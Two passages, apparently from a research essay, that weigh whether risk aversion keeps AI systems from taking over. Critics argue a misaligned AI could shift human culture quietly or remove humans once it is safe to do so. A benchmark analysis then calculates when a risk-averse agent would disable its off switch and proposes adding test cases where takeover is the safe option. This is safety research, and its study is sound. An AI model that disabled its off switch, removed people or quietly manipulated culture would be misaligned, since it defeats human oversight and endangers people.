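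Online critics of the proposal doubted that takeover has to be a gamble. An AI might slowly shift human culture towards what it wants, or use many small influences that nobody would notice individually. One critic suggested that a misaligned AI might see humans as a permanent risk to its plans, and so prefer to remove them once it could do so safely. A defender of the proposal replied that, until AI systems are far more capable than people, quiet methods would be less effective and would require many actions that humans could monitor. The disagreement is partly about how persuasive AI systems will become. If quiet methods are safe and effective, a cautious AI would have more reason to choose them than a bold one, which might prefer a quicker and riskier route.

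The existing tests of risk-averse language models don't include cases where taking control is the safe option. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, rebelling always meant accepting a lower chance of an immense payment, as in the third row of the table. A model could answer every question correctly and still disable its off switch in the situation of the first row, where control pays less but is certain. If the returns were in dollars, a CARA agent with β above about 0.047 would disable the switch. At the benchmark's target of β = 0.01, the agent would leave the switch alone, because it would value doing so at about 92 and disabling it at 60, but it would disable the switch for a sure 95. Adding questions in which takeover is the safe option would test whether training a model to avoid gambles also teaches it to remove the people who could interrupt it.
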